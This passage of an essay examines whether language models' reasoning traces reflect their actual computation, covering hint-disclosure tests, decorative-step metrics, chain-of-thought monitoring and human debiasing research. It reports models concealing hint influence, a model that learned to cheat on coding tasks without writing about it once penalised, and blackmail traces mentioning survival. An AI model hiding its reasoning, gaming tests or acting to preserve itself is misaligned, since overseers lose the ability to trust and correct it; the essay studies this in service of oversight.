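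| From another problem | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% |

In the mazes, irrelevant traces helped as much as relevant ones. On a more open type of maze, models trained with irrelevant traces did even better, solving 89.1 per cent against 56.2 per cent for those trained with relevant ones. The models trained with irrelevant traces never produced a trace that was a valid search of the maze they were given. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from a consistent pattern in its training data rather than from the meaning of the steps.

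The mathematics results limit that conclusion, because models with swapped traces did slightly worse than models that wrote no trace, and on long problems only the relevant traces helped much. But a trace still didn't have to be readable. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace, the model still solved 98.5 per cent of the longest trained problems, although none of its traces passed their checks.

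They also found that training a model only on valid traces doesn't guarantee that it will produce valid ones. A model trained this way solved 58 per cent of problems about 50 per cent longer than any in its training data, but 31.6 per cent of those correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of the invalid traces were correct in form and arithmetic, and the researchers found the mistakes only by comparing the traces with the quantities the problem called for. A reader following the story line by line could easily miss such mistakes.

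These models are tiny and learned from artificial texts, with no training on ordinary English. Puduppully and colleagues say that the results don't extend directly to frontier systems. The experiments show that a trace can help a model without being a meaningful account of the problem. They don't show that the English in a large model's trace has no effect on what the model does, and Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment with locked files suggests that it had an effect in at least one model.

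Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view from Kambhampati. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model was "reasoning like a human would" when it solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, and that anyone could look at the released chain of thought. The essay points out that OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two experts produced with another model's help. Because the summary was edited for human readers, it is poor evidence that the original resembled human thought.

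### Measuring decorative steps

A large model's trace may contain both steps that contribute to the answer and steps that only appear to. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to separate them with a True-Thinking Score. They interrupt the trace just after a step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the model's confidence in the answer it gave after the full trace. They then repeat this after altering the step, the steps before it, or both. They alter a step by changing each number in it by up to 3. If the step being tested contains no numbers, they delete it.

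Let P(context, step) be the model's confidence in that answer. The score combines two differences:

N = P(intact, intact) − P(intact, altered)

S = P(altered, intact) − P(altered, altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|N| + |S|)

N measures whether the step is necessary when everything before it is sound, and S measures whether the step can still lead the model to the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong. Suppose that altering "24 − 3 = 21" in the egg problem lowers the model's confidence in 21 from 0.99 to 0.79. With the earlier numbers altered too, confidence is 0.60 with the original step and 0.10 without it. N is then 0.20, S is 0.50, and the score is 0.35. N alone would have missed most of the effect, so measuring S as well partly addresses the problem of overdetermination.

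Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a 7-billion-parameter model's traces on harder competition problems, only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3 per cent above 0.7. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps and asking the model again largely preserved its accuracy.

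Some of the decorative steps were checks. In an octagon problem, a model had already found a side length of 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and recalculated the length to more decimal places. Every sentence of that check scored below 0.005.

This alone doesn't make the check a pretence. A person who repeats a sum and gets the same result also ends up where they started. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence from cases in which a check had something to correct. They altered the earlier steps to point to a wrong answer and left a correct check in place. The model sometimes gave the wrong answer despite the check. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it use the check, they corrected up to about 51 per cent of these cases.

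The score probably overstates how much of a trace is decorative. It depends on forcing the model to answer early, which Bogdan and colleagues found can hide the importance of a plan. It also relies on altered numbers, and Kang and colleagues showed that a model may use another source when a number looks wrong. Once a model is nearly certain of its answer, almost any step will score close to zero. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as a probe, not a definitive test.

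### Answers settled before the text ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for traces in which deliberation continues after the model has in effect reached its answer. They used multiple-choice questions and tried to predict the model's final choice from successive points in the trace, using three methods. They applied a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. They also interrupted the model and made it answer. Finally, they used a monitor, a separate language model that was given only the text so far and classified whether it indicated an answer.

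If the probe can predict the choice long before the monitor can, the text lags behind the computation. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the monitor became more accurate over the trace. A difference near zero means they improved at about the same rate.

| | General knowledge questions | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

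R1's traces differ clearly between easy and hard questions. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave one option a probability of more than 90 per cent from the start, and that never changed. On the science questions, the probe and the monitor started near chance and improved together, as we would expect if the model was working out the answer as it wrote. GPT-OSS-120B shows the same pattern less clearly.

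High confidence on the probe doesn't always mean the model has settled on an answer, though. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer based on an older version of the language. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. Someone who stopped the trace at 90 per cent would have wrongly concluded that the remaining steps had no effect on the answer.

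The results on words like "wait" are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts of belief. In R1's general-knowledge traces, such moments made up 4.5 per cent of steps in ordinary traces and 2.0 per cent in traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90 per cent. The difference is real, but these moments were still about half as common when the probe found no doubt.

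The timing of words like "wait" was no more reliable. R1 reconsidered about twice as often just after a shift in the probe on general knowledge questions, but not on the science questions. In GPT-OSS-120B, the words tended to come before the shift. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers counted as "just after". A "wait" is therefore modest evidence that the model was uncertain at some point in the trace, but poor evidence that its answer changed where the word appears.

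### What hint tests show

Performative steps are text that the computation may not need. Hint tests check for the opposite fault, an influence that the text leaves out. Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models predate the ones now trained at length to write traces.

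Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on reasoning models with six kinds of hint. They measured how often the trace disclosed the hint when the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces disclosed it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and found higher rates of acknowledgement. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the wrong answer a hint suggested, 69.7 per cent of the traces acknowledged the hint. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure, though Young's more explicit hints may explain part of the difference.

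Who reads the traces also matters. Young scored them in two ways. One method searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the answer depended on the hint.

| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
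| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The expected answer of an automatic grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Nearly every trace that followed the professor's opinion seems to have mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half as presenting that opinion as a reason for the answer. A single "faithfulness rate" can therefore mean either how often traces mention an influence or how often they present it as a reason.

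*Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a post about research done with an automated system at Redwood Research, found the same sensitivity. Claude 3 Opus judged the same R1 traces to be far less faithful than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did. The older judge's result was close to the figure from Chen, Benton and colleagues.

The Redwood study found that all 30 models it compared disclosed a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was correct. The median gap was 34 percentage points. It fell to 21 points when any mention of the hint counted as disclosure, and to 19 points on the full measure when the researchers left out questions that the models sometimes answered correctly unaided. One plausible reason for the gap is that when a hint is correct, the model can write a valid derivation that doesn't need it. Whatever the cause, a hint's undisclosed influence will be hardest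 to notice in the traces that read best. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and seldom disclosed them, but researchers can see only summaries of those models' traces.

A trace is a better place than a final answer to look for what influenced a model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. The hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4 per cent of cases, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent.

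It is still hard to interpret a trace that doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint isn't the same as being unfaithful, because a model's computation may not reduce to steps that a text could fully report. Macar and colleagues found that a hint can make an answer slightly more likely at every point, which leaves no single moment to report. Models also leave out hints that had no visible effect. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67 to 76 per cent of cases despite a misleading cue, and many didn't mention the cue in those cases.

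### When the work has to go through the text

Most hint tests unintentionally make it easy for a model to conceal that it used the hint. A model can adopt a professor's suggested answer within one round of computation, so it never has to write about the professor. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis called *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It replaced simple hints with ones that the models could use only by working through several written steps. The models then disclosed the hint in nearly every case. The analysis also found that a detector could usually identify from the trace when a model had used a simple hint, even when the model didn't write that it had.

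Work that is too long for a single forward pass has to go through the text of the trace, whether or not there is a thinker who wants to be open. This is a firmer basis for reading traces than trust in their tone.

Traces also help predict what models do. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote beforehand that it would. A monitor given these traces caught much more of the cheating than one given only the actions. When the researchers penalised the model for traces that revealed the plan, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

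*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025), also from OpenAI, tested this more widely by checking whether a monitor could work out facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or whether a hint changed its answer. Monitors again did better with the trace than with the actions alone, and longer traces generally helped. Most of the frontier models were fairly easy to monitor, though none perfectly, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use hadn't made them much harder to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) also scored frontier models highly on whether a person could follow the trace and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. It warns that readers can infer little from such scores about a model that is trying to evade its overseers.

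*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several rival laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute, calls this opportunity fragile. One reason is that the protection covers only work that has to go through the text, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that models can now do a good deal of work without writing it out. In the small models that Puduppully and colleagues trained, harder problems made the traces more necessary but also more often invalid.

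### Claims that a trace can support

A trace is good evidence that a topic came up. If it discusses the professor's opinion, the model produced those words and then had them in its input at every later step. An overseer can say that the opinion was part of the process without assuming that someone pondered it. A topic's absence is much weaker evidence that it played no part, because models leave out hints that changed their answers as well as hints that didn't.

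It is just as easy to confirm that a trace contains a stated aim, and the aim can help predict what the model will do. How much it helps depends on the kind of aim. A plan to cheat on a test names an action, so an overseer can check whether the action followed. A motive is harder to use, since even the declarations about survival in the blackmail traces had almost no effect on the decision. Puduppully and colleagues mention a 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research in which one agent wrote in its trace about possibly sacrificing its own success for a group of agents. The quotation shows that the agent produced such a passage, but not that concern for the group explains what the agent did.

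When readers picture a thinker behind a trace, the claim they infer most readily is that one step led to another, which is also the claim the text supports least. A reader who pictures someone pausing at "wait", finding a slip and correcting it has already inferred two causal links. Both links may be right in some traces, as in the Python question, but distinguishing that trace from the one about the New World Order required a probe.

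An overseer can often manage without such links. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe two cases in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In one, a monitor correctly distinguished answers that a hint had changed from those it hadn't, although seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In the other, about security flaws in software, they found internal signals that influenced the models' output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, even when given the reference answer.

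## Whether story reading explains the errors

Research on stories suggests why people might name the wrong steps in a trace. The argument runs as follows:

1. Readers infer causal links by default.
2. The links they infer connect the things that a text describes.
3. Reasoning traces contain the cues that lead readers to infer such links.
4. The model's own dependencies are different.
5. Overseers therefore misattribute dependence, naming steps that the model did not rely on.

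### How well the premises hold

The reading-time evidence doesn't support the simple claim that readers assume causes by default. French students read causes no faster than plain sequences of events, and people reading about spray cans read a "because" without working out the premise behind it. The evidence is consistent with the weaker claim that people accept a causal link when the content allows one and something prompts them to look for it. The weaker claim is enough for the argument, because an overseer who asks how a model reached its answer is already looking for causes. But the narrative test by Levy and colleagues can't confirm it, because the test required participants to name a cause.

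The instructions in that test also count against the second premise. They stayed on screen throughout and defined the crucial step as one whose absence "would cause the AI to generate a significantly different target step". Anyone who followed them would have been thinking about sentences and a machine, not about sheep or glasses. But being told to predict a machine didn't give participants any knowledge of it, and they got no feedback, so they had little to go on except the content of the steps and the wording of the hint. The premise is probably right, but Levy and colleagues don't report asking anyone why they chose a step.

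Traces contain cues that suggest a thinker. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that reflective, first-person wording encourages readers to describe a system as "thinking", though they offer no experiment to support this. But traces can also make poor stories, and a reader who gets lost in one may not build a story at all. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's traces the least interpretable and found them the most demanding and frustrating to read. Lee and colleagues add that verification, which is common in traces, rarely appears in well-organised news or argument.

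That objection is weaker for the narrative test, where every target was among the first 20 steps of a school arithmetic solution. It is also weaker for tidied versions of a trace. Lack and colleagues note that many products show users a summary instead of the full trace. When Chen and colleagues prepared the longer explanations for their hiring study, they told a model to write in the first person, "like an ongoing narrative". The cues are therefore often present, but it is unknown whether they produce the links that readers name.

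Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how hard the problem is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions from Google's Gemma-2-9B, altered one step, cut everything after it and had the model continue. On GSM8K, the source of the problems in the narrative test, only 3.9 per cent of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, compared with 22.3 per cent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Because the alterations differed between the sets, Jia and Mu also ran a harder arithmetic task in which they changed only numbers, and 64.5 per cent of those continuations ended in a wrong answer.

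On hard problems, then, a reader who assumes that the model uses what it has written will often be right. The pattern is weaker in at least one model trained for reasoning, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was less likely to follow the altered steps. A model can also rely on its trace even if the links between particular steps don't match the text, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues found on competition mathematics. The premise therefore holds for the narrative test but only partly for the harder problems on which overseers most need help.

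Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because story reading causes errors only where the cues point away from the step that mattered. Narrated and causal links sometimes coincide, as they did for the subtraction in the dance-class problem, and a story reader is then right. Some cues also carry information. Macar and colleagues found that "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when a hint had nudged the model towards an answer. Lee and colleagues found that 78.1 per cent of the steps a model went on to approve were correct, compared with 45.6 per cent of those it rejected or doubted. But a step can be correct without the answer depending on it, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after a model had settled on its answer.

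### Four rival explanations

Both the low scores and the fact that many readers chose the same wrong step need explaining. An explanation can account for one without the other, and several explanations may be true together.

**A noisy answer key.** *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) describes a test of how easily a model's output changes when the model always picks the most probable token. Three changes to how the software processed a prompt, but not to the prompt itself, each altered between 60 and 69 per cent of 150 outputs. Rerunning 60 prompts with the same setup altered no outputs. At 5.6 per cent of positions in GSM8K answers, the two most probable tokens were so close that a single rounding step could swap them. At that rate, a 15-token sentence has a 58 per cent chance of containing at least one such position. Deleting a whole sentence disturbs the computation more than rounding does.

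The answer key to the narrative test probably contains accidents of this kind. They could explain why a popular choice counted as wrong, but not why it was popular, because participants never saw the key.

**Participants may have answered a question about logic.** The instructions called the right step "crucial", which could describe a premise as well as a cause. In one problem, Josh buys a house and repairs raise its value by 150 per cent. Qwen3 wrote "Wait, 100% increase is doubling", and most participants traced this to an earlier sentence saying that a 100 per cent increase would double the value. The step with the measured effect restated the 150 per cent rise. In all four published questions where at least half of the participants chose the same wrong step, that step contained material that the target sentence used or questioned.

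A reader following the solver's goals would sometimes have chosen differently from the participants. In the download problem, most participants chose the sentence about the restart over the solver's plan, which was the correct step. In the saleswoman problem, the target sentence assigned a variable to the number of vacuum cleaners she started with. Most participants chose the sentence listing her sales over the goal behind the assignment, "We need to figure out how many she started with", although the hint repeated the goal's wording. In the dance class problem, however, most participants did choose the goal. For "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", they chose the announced task, "Let me calculate 25% of 16", over the subtraction that had produced the 16. These few questions tend to favor the logical reading over the goal-based one, but nobody designed them to separate the two.

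**An unfamiliar task.** Participants had no training, which could explain their low scores. But unfamiliarity alone doesn't make any particular wrong step more likely, so it can explain why participants chose the same wrong steps only if newcomers fall back on a shared habit. That habit might be either story reading or logic.

Readers' errors may come from information missing from the text, since language models that read traces also do badly. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) removed each step in turn and measured how much less probable the later steps became. On GSM8K, the resulting attributions matched the model's behaviour better than those from a language model asked to name the dependencies between steps, by as much as 70 to 165 per cent depending on the model. However, the scoring also relied on removing steps, which favoured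 their method.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* contains evidence on both sides. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text and classified steps as important or removable with at most 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 for guessing. Small classifiers trained on the activations of the model that wrote the trace reached at least 80 per cent. However, the classifiers did just as well with activations from a different model that had only read the trace, and that model must have got the information from the text and its own training.

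A suitable reader can therefore succeed at this task, so the claim that the text never contains enough information is too strong. However, the comparison favours the classifiers, because they had labelled examples and Gemini had none. The labels also mark which steps the model needed for a correct answer, not which deletion changes the next sentence.

Gemini's mistakes also had a pattern. In all ten combinations of model and problem set, removing steps in Gemini's ranked order left the researchers with more steps they couldn't remove than a random order did. A reader with no information and no preferences should have matched the random order. Gemini's procedure included an extra selection stage, which may account for part of the difference, but its ranking seems to have been misleading as well as uninformed.

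### What the agreement and the below-chance score can settle

On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step, usually a wrong one. Their answers would have scattered if the text had given them no information and they had shared no habits, so missing information alone can't explain the agreement. It could still explain the low scores if people who couldn't find the answer fell back on the same habit.

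The most popular option was correct on 20 of the 50 questions. If popularity were unrelated to the correct answer and the questions were independent, a result that good would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. Participants were therefore getting some information, whether from the traces or from the hints.

Readers must have shared some preferences to score as low as 20.9 per cent on Qwen3's traces, where guessing would give 25 per cent, but those preferences needn't have steered them away from the causal step in general. If 80 people guessed independently on about 25 questions, a score that low would be very unlikely. Shared preferences make the average score vary more. Suppose that half of the readers choose the same option on each question, the rest split evenly among the other three, and the popular option has no connection with the key. They would then score 50 per cent on about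 a quarter of the questions and 17 per cent on the others. The average over 25 questions would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so 20.9 per cent would be only about one and a half standard deviations below chance.

By the same calculation, the 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces is more than four standard deviations above chance. Luck is a poor explanation for that, so those questions probably had answers that readers could sometimes work out.

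Neither result can tell us whether people read for story or for logic, because readers share both habits. Premises are visible in the text, and trained annotators agree closely on textual links, so people looking for premises should often choose the same step. They should also often be wrong, because premises restated from the problem are overdetermined. A reader who consistently looks for premises could therefore score below chance without imagining a thinker behind the text.

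### An experiment that could decide

No published experiment appears to have changed a trace's connectives, step order or first-person wording and then measured which dependencies readers name. The closest is *Watching AI Think* (2026), which varied whether a chatbot's visible thinking was emotionally supportive, expert or absent, and measured how warm, empathic and competent the chatbot seemed. Chen and colleagues did not compare first-person with impersonal wording.

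Researchers have made similar changes to see how models respond. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) suppressed words such as "wait" and "hmm". Performance held steady or improved in several settings, and the models could still check their work. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that two large models answered graduate-level science questions just as accurately from traces with shuffled lines. Wording and order can therefore matter much less to a model's answer than a reader would expect, but neither study tested readers.

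The deciding experiment needs traces in which the story cue and the logic point to different steps. The invented egg problem, without its filler remark, shows how to make them:

- Four trays of six eggs make 24 eggs. Broken eggs cannot be sold. So 21 eggs are left.
- Broken eggs cannot be sold. Four trays of six eggs make 24 eggs. So 21 eggs are left.

Both versions have the same premises, but a different step comes just before "so". Other versions would drop the "so", or replace "let me work out the total" with "the total is as follows". Combining the two orders, with or without "so", and the two voices gives eight versions of each trace, and each participant would see only one.

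Participants would choose one of four steps (the logical premise, the step the cue favours, a step with a measured causal effect, or an unrelated step) or answer "none of these" or "can't tell". Half would answer the deletion question, and half would say which step the target needs as a premise. A separate group would first see worked examples with feedback. The main measure would be how often people choose the cued step, which requires no answer key. To score accuracy as well, researchers would run the model many times with and without each step. They would do this separately for every version, because the edits might also change which steps the model depends on.

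| Explanation | Cue moves, logic stays the same | Question asks for a premise | Key uses repeated runs | Readers get feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story reading | Choices follow the cue | Choices move to the premise | Scores stay low | Scores rise if the habit can change |
| Logical reading | Choices stay on the premise | Choices stay the same | Scores stay low | Scores rise if readers grasp the difference |
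| Noisy key | No prediction | No prediction | Scores rise | Little change on the old key |
| Unfamiliar task | No prediction | No prediction | Scores stay low | Scores rise |
| Missing information | No prediction | No prediction | Scores stay low | Scores stay low |

The first two columns separate story reading from logic, and the last two test the other explanations. Detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in choices of the cued step takes about 350 independent answers per version. Collecting that many is feasible, since the narrative test collected 4,000 in total. But the study would need many more than 15 problems, because one unusual trace can affect the answers of everyone who reads it.

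Moving the "so" would most likely shift only some of the choices. If it raised choices of a step from 20 to 35 per cent, the cue would account for 15 percentage points, and the remaining choices would need another explanation.

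## Which reading habits training can change

Even if feedback raised readers' scores in such an experiment, the scores alone wouldn't show what the readers had learned. They might have stopped inferring that one step caused another, or they might still make the inference but have learned not to rely on it. They might also have learned to test the model instead of judging from the text.

People looking at an optical illusion may see one line as longer than another even when they know the two are equal, but they can still give the right answer or measure the lines. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, compare false beliefs about causes to optical illusions because both can affect anyone under the right conditions. They consider scientific thinking the best safeguard, but say that people have to learn it.

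Each kind of change would need different evidence:

| What training changes | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The inference no longer arises | After reading, people confirm the supposed link no faster than readers of a control text |
| The reader no longer relies on it | People still confirm it faster, but answer "can't tell" when nothing supports it and accept links that are real |
| The reader runs a test | Given the chance, people ask for reruns with and without the step, and follow the result |

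Any such experiment needs some real links as well as false ones, because otherwise a reader who had become suspicious of everything would look like a better judge.

### Asking what happens without the cause

A causal illusion is a belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. Psychologists often study it with a fictional drug. Participants decide which patients receive the drug, see who recovers, and then rate how well it works. The quantity they need is

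ΔP = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without it)

If 75 per cent of patients recover with or without a drug, ΔP (the difference between the two recovery rates) is zero and the drug is useless. But someone who gives it to nearly every patient sees many recoveries and has few untreated patients to compare them with.

*Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia, Blanco and colleagues, 2013) tested an 80-minute lesson against this illusion on 62 adolescents at a summer camp. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of it in ordinary lessons with 1,668 students at 40 Spanish schools. Instructors had students wear a metal ring and persuaded 90 per cent of them that it improved their performance at least a little. The instructors then revealed that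 the ring did nothing and explained which comparisons the students had left out. To judge a cold remedy, for example, one needs to know how many people recover without it. Control classes attended a workshop on astronomy and space travel.

Trained students gave the useless drug lower ratings than untrained students did. Martínez and colleagues report the effect as d = 0.48, but their test statistic shows that this figure is a rank-biserial correlation. It means that if we pick one trained and one untrained student at random, the untrained student will give the useless drug the higher rating about 74 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. With no effect, this would be 50 per cent. The two groups rated an effective drug about equally, so the lesson had not just made students more sceptical.

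Six months later, 254 trained students and 94 untrained ones did a similar task about injections that make aliens harmless. In about 63 per cent of pairs of one trained and one untrained student, the untrained student now gave the higher rating. The effect of the lesson therefore lasted, even on a problem with a new story, but it was weaker.

Trained students also checked more often what happened without the useless drug. Just after the lesson they gave it to 53 per cent of patients, compared with 66 per cent in the control group. After six months the figures were 60 and 66 per cent. In the large study, this change in behaviour statistically accounted for a little under a third of the lesson's effect on ratings. The rest may have come from students paying more attention to the untreated patients they saw. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal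 beliefs* (Barberia, Tubau and colleagues, 2018) reports that a similar short lesson also worked for university students.

These results are good evidence that people can learn to compare cases with and without a cause. They don't show whether training removes the illusion or students still experience it and learn to overrule it, because the studies measured considered ratings rather than quick responses. An overseer would have to run the model again to apply the lesson, because a finished trace has no equivalent of the untreated patients.

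### Thinking of other explanations

Students can also learn to think of rival explanations without immediately changing their verdict. Seifert, Harrington and colleagues (2022), in *Causal theory error in college students’ understanding of science studies*, gave psychology students a ten-minute worksheet about a real mistake, in which 20 American states made an advanced algebra course compulsory after a study found that 84 per cent of top earners had taken one at school. The worksheet asked what else might explain the link and suggested possibilities such as going to a better school.

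The 97 students who completed all three sessions evaluated new science reports before the worksheet, just after it and a week later. The table gives their average scores.

| | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms of the causal claim (0–4) | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Kinds of causal explanation drawn (0–4) | 1.68 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| Rated support for the claim (1–5) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.10 |

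Just after the worksheet, students offered more criticisms and more explanations, but they still thought the evidence supported the original claim as strongly as before. One student gave a study the highest quality rating but wrote that it was "bad—makes causation claims". Seifert and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflected whether the evidence was consistent with the claim rather than whether it ruled out other explanations.

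The same distinction matters for a trace. If a trace says "Broken eggs cannot be sold" and concludes that 21 eggs are left, the model may have used that remark, or it may have subtracted 3 from 24 without using it. A reader trained in this way might list both possibilities and still favour the one that the text suggests.

The study had no control group, so practice may explain some of the gains. Training may also overcorrect. *Improving the teaching of “correlation does not equal causation” in Introductory Psychology* describes students who wrongly concluded that a correlational study rules out a causal link. An overseer who learned only that traces mislead might likewise dismiss steps that the model did use.

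### One session, then a different problem

People often learn to avoid a bias in the examples they practised and then fall for it elsewhere. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether one training session could have wider effects. In one of their video games, players look for a missing neighbour, make decisions that tend to elicit biases, and get personal feedback followed by practice problems. According to City, University of London's *video games improve decision making*, this kind of training reduced three biases by about 46 per cent immediately and 35 per cent over the long term, compared with about 19 and 20 per cent for a training video. In a second experiment on three other biases, the game's advantage was smaller, with reductions of 32 per cent against the video's 25 immediately and 24 against 19 later.

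One exercise in the game closely resembles the removal test. A cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour turns out well, and players must work out whether the honey was responsible. They learn to bake another cake without the honey, keeping everything else the same.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the game affected a decision that students didn't connect with it. Graduate business students in Paris played it for 80 to 100 minutes. In a separate class, they decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. One graph in the case showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and seemed inconclusive. Students had to compare it with another graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold weather.

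In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2 per cent of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had, a relative reduction of 19 per cent. The online abstract gives this figure correctly, but the printed abstract gives 29 per cent.

Students chose their own training sessions, so those who trained early may have differed from those who trained late. To address this, Sellier and colleagues compared the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case. Of those who had already trained, 48.0 per cent chose to race, against 72.7 per cent of those who had not, which makes it less likely that the better decision makers had simply signed up earlier. The evidence on how long the effect lasts is weaker. Among the 57 students who had trained at least 43 days earlier, 63.2 per cent chose to race,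 which is lower than the untrained figure, but with so few students the difference could easily be chance.

The training therefore transferred to a new problem, although most trained students still made the wrong choice. It taught them to look for evidence against their first idea, and in the racing case that evidence was in the other graph.

### Causes that survive correction

An overseer may read a trace and decide that a particular sentence led to the answer. Research on corrected news stories suggests that the sentence may still influence how the overseer explains the answer, even after a rerun shows that it made no difference.

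In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire, including an early report that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders and a later correction that the closet had been empty. These readers remembered the facts just as well as a control group that learned from the start that the closet was empty, but they referred to the paint and gas more often when explaining the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was large in the original study (d = 1.52), and *I know It's false* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) found it again with 44 French-speaking participants.

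The effect seems to depend on whether the false information supplies a cause. Johnson and Seifert report in a conference paper that discredited information affected people's inferences when it gave the story a causal structure, but not when the text mentioned the same content in passing. One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the reader's account, and people prefer a faulty account to an incomplete one.

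In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang tested whether warning readers beforehand would make them rely less on information that was later withdrawn. Students read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly, and a later message withdrew that detail. The researchers then counted how often each student's answers relied on the passengers being old, for example by saying that the passengers were too frail to climb out.

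| What students received | Average references to elderly passengers |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 |
| Correction only | 4.04 |
| Correction and a general warning | 3.36 |
| Correction and a specific warning | 2.12 |
| Correction and another account of the passengers | 2.22 |
| Correction, specific warning and another account | 1.04 |

The general warning, that reporters don't always check facts, had no reliable effect across the whole group. The specific warning, which explained the continued influence effect with two examples, roughly halved the references compared with a correction alone. Students who received it remembered the rest of the story equally well and wrote about as much, so they had not just become more cautious about answering. In the separate experiment shown in the last row, 17 of the 42 students still made at least one reference to elderly passengers.

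Psychologists disagree about whether a warning changes how readers build their understanding of an event or makes them check their memory more carefully when they answer questions about it. Ecker and colleagues favour the second explanation. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports evidence for the first from an experiment with 435 people. Participants read that a company had poisoned a town's water and later that no evidence supported this. Information about each source's credibility affected their conclusions only if they received it before reading that source's claim. Participants' understanding of the event, measured during reading, fully accounted for the effect of the accuser's credibility.

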